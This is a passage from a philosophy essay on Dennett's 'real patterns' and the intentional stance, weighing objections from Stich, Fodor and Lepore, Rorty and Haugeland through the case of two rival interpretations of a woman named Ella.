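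In 1981, Dennett called *radically* different interpretations of human beings important in theory but "practically negligible". He borrowed an analogy with codebreaking from John McCarthy. Three letters of a simple cipher might stand for "cat" or "dog", but a whole page will hardly ever make sense in two unrelated ways, and a human life provides far more to interpret than a page does. This is a good reason not to expect two completely different accounts of Ella to work equally well. It has less force against Brown and Jones, who agree about most things. A coded message also had an original text, which makes one decoding correct even if two fit, whereas Dennett denies that there has to be an original in Ella's case.

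### How much irrationality can an interpretation allow?

Interpreters often disagree about how to treat a person's mistakes. Dennett's method starts with a perfectly rational agent, and Stich argues that it handles ordinary errors badly. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little change, Stich supposes that the boy is not yet good at sums, rather than that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat.

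Watching the boy serve a few more customers would usually show which explanation is right. A boy who undervalued quarters would short-change everyone who paid with one, and would hand over a quarter when he owed 23 cents. A cheat would give the wrong change only in his own favour, while a boy who was bad at sums would sometimes give too much change and sometimes too little. Most disagreements about what people think can be settled in this way, so there is no need to call them indeterminate.

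Stich's deeper complaint is that we can't use Dennett's concept of belief to describe irrational people. He describes an astronaut who sets his controls wrongly because he forgets to allow for the gravity of an asteroid he can see through the window. A perfectly rational agent would not forget. He also describes a successful, healthy writer who has many friends but says he wants to die, and eventually kills himself. If we may attribute to people only the desires they *ought* to have, we can't say that he wanted to die. The same rule, applied strictly, would make us favour Jones's account of Ella before anyone had looked at the record.

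Dennett usually answers that perfect rationality is only a starting point. In passages that Stich quotes, he admits that people also rely on what they have learnt about human failings, but insists that this knowledge rests on a framework of rationality. He was reluctant to build a fixed amount of error into the concept of belief, and compared doing so to adding a chess rule that allows a certain number of illegal moves.

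Stich thinks we measure other people against ourselves rather than against the ideal. When we say that Ella believes her life is pointless, we are saying that she is in a state similar to the one that would lead *us* to say so. This explains why we easily understand a man who has miscalculated his bank balance but struggle to understand someone whose mistakes we can't imagine making ourselves.

Stich's view describes everyday practice better than the strict version of Dennett's, but it gives different interpreters different standards. Fodor and Lepore point out that this alone would not make belief subjective, because whether John is in the state that would normally make Smith say "it's raining" is a fact about John and Smith. They reject this kind of view because it ties what a person can believe to what an interpreter can say. But a three-year-old who hears his father talking about philosophy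 may rightly think that his father has beliefs the child can't understand or express.

### Can one check a single belief on its own?

Fodor and Lepore also deny that interpretation plays any part in whether someone has a belief. They find it mysterious "how you could make facts out of stances", or how a stance could make a fact disappear. They would presumably say that either Ella wants to die or she doesn't, however Brown and Jones interpret her.

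Fodor and Lepore argue that one can predict people's thoughts and actions without assuming that people are rational. A reliable regularity is enough to predict that the moon will look larger to someone when it is near the horizon, or that a chess player who always falls for knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, will fall for the next one. Fodor and Lepore think there may be laws linking one mental state to another, whether or not the link is rational. Such laws might let us check Ella's beliefs one at a time, and so choose between Brown and Jones.

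Dennett (1993), in *Back from the Drawing Board*, replied that nobody can check a belief in isolation. Fodor and Lepore had suggested that ascribing beliefs would still be useful if people drew an obvious conclusion from their beliefs in only 87 per cent of cases. Dennett asked how anyone would identify the 13 per cent of cases in which they didn't. Suppose Jay says that the party is at Sally's house, and that if it is at her house she will be there, but denies that she will be there. His denial is the best possible evidence that we have misunderstood one of his first two statements.

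Dennett imagines a 999-page true-or-false questionnaire on which 13 per cent of the relevant answers clash in this way. We would then ask people what they had taken the questionnaire's sentences to mean. Even if we found sentences in their brains, somebody would still have to translate them and show that the brain stored them as beliefs and not just as memorised sentences.

Fodor and Lepore's chess player shows that people can be predictable without being perfectly rational. But he falls for a fork only if he knows the rules and is trying to win, so the prediction relies on his being rational in most other ways. Dennett therefore has the stronger argument about single beliefs, but this doesn't show that ties like the one over Ella ever occur. Someone solving a crossword also has to check each answer against the others, yet a good crossword has only one solution.

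Fodor and Lepore also argue that beliefs could not have helped our ancestors survive if nobody really has any. Dennett replies that the same reasoning would imply that a low centre of gravity cannot help keep a sailing boat upright unless centres of gravity are real in the way atoms are. This is a fair reply to the charge that his view makes beliefs useless. It helps less with Ella, because a boat never has two equally good candidates for its centre of gravity.

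### Rorty and the astrologers

Dennett says that if two patterns are equally real, the choice between them is "up to the observer". This doesn't weaken his reply that folk psychology, unlike astrology, wins bets, although it seems to concede Rorty's view that the pattern is only in the eye of the beholder. Someone who answers 100 yes-or-no questions by tossing a fair coin will score about 50, and will reach 80 less than once in a billion attempts. Brown and Jones are tied, but both do far better than an astrologer who only matches the coin.

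This claim is empirical and could have turned out false. Dennett imagined people whose behaviour astrology did predict, and called them astrological systems. As far as anyone knows, there are none, but if there were, we would want to know why astrology worked on them.

Dennett also compares folk psychology with a nautical chart. A sailor off the coast of Maine does better with an up-to-date chart than with a road map of Kansas, because the chart shows where the hazards are. If two charts differ about a rock, the sailor can go and look, but with Ella one can look only at what she does, and Brown and Jones have already been scored on how well they predict that.

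Dennett later admitted that he had been unfair to Rorty in labelling his view "irrealism". Rorty wanted philosophers to stop taking the dispute over realism seriously, and Dennett had some sympathy with this. But Dennett would not extend his view of the mind to everything else. He held that there is a fact about whether Lee Harvey Oswald, who shot President Kennedy, was in league with Jack Ruby, who shot Oswald, even if nobody ever discovers it.

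### What counts as part of the pattern?

Two people who bet on one of Dennett's printed frames can agree on which dots are black. But Dennett says that the dots in Brown's and Jones's pictures of Ella stand for beliefs and desires, not for movements of her body, so Brown and Jones disagree about the dots themselves.

The philosopher John Haugeland raised this kind of problem in his essay "Pattern and Being". He complained that Dennett wavered between asking whether a pattern is real and asking whether its elements are. Dennett accepted the criticism and said he had meant to ask about a pattern's *features*, which exist only as features of that pattern.

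Haugeland also argued that if patterns are arrangements of elements, observers must recognise the elements first. Dennett disagreed, because someone may read a distant word as "boat" from its context and only then make out the "b". The word is still nothing more than its letters in order, so he saw no reason to give up the idea that patterns are arrangements of elements.

According to a reader in Streetlight's *Reading for Feburary* (2016), an online discussion of the essay, Haugeland's own view goes further in holding that an object exists only as part of a larger pattern, which sets standards the object could fail to meet. The objects and the standards are equally basic. A piece of wood, for example, is a knight only within a game that allows it some moves and forbids others. Likewise, something counts as Ella's belief only as part of a largely rational pattern of thought and action, so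 one could not first list her beliefs and then look for order among them.

If this is right, even the question "Did Ella kill herself?" isn't neutral. A death is suicide only if the person meant to die, and Jones might call her death an accident. To compare their scores fairly, Brown and Jones need questions whose answers they would check in the same way, such as whether she ordered the steak or whether she is alive next month. Their scores on those questions don't depend on who is interpreting her. But Haugeland's view also implies that there is no neutral list of Ella's beliefs that anyone could use to check the two accounts. This supports Dennett's conclusion with a different argument.

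### Tolerance for error

Suppose that all 20 disagreements are about whether Ella is in danger, and that Brown always says yes and Jones always says no. Brown has then given ten false alarms, and Jones has missed ten real dangers. A doctor would rely on Brown, because missing a danger is much worse than making an unnecessary visit. Somebody with very few doctors to send might rely on Jones. Each would choose according to which kind of mistake does more harm in their situation, but Brown and Jones would still have made ten mistakes each.

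The patterns are therefore no more subjective than the scores. Each account saves about 28 bits per 100 questions compared with listing the answers. If the details peculiar to Ella take 1,000 bits to state, the savings will offset them after about 3,600 questions, no matter who asks. Accepting both patterns doesn't require accepting every pattern, as McAllister does, because most of the accounts of Ella that one could invent would predict her answers no better than a coin toss.

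What Ella believes is harder to settle independently of the observer. "Ella wants to die" and "Ella does not want to die" can't both be true, even if both patterns are real. Dennett wrote in 1981 that having a belief means being a system whose *best* interpretation, the one that predicts most, includes that belief. When two interpretations tie for best, the natural fix is to say that Ella believes whatever they agree on, and that there is no fact about the rest. Dennett similarly said that there may be no fact about exactly what people believe when they deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs, but that when and why this happens is "a matter of objective fact".

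That repair requires deciding which interpretations count as equally good. Someone who accepts a few more errors in return for a simpler account will count more rival interpretations as equally good, and will find fewer beliefs on which they all agree. So tolerance for error affects what we may say Ella believes, as well as which account of her we use. This effect is limited to beliefs on which good interpretations differ. If every account that predicts her well includes a desire to talk about football on Mondays, then she has that desire.
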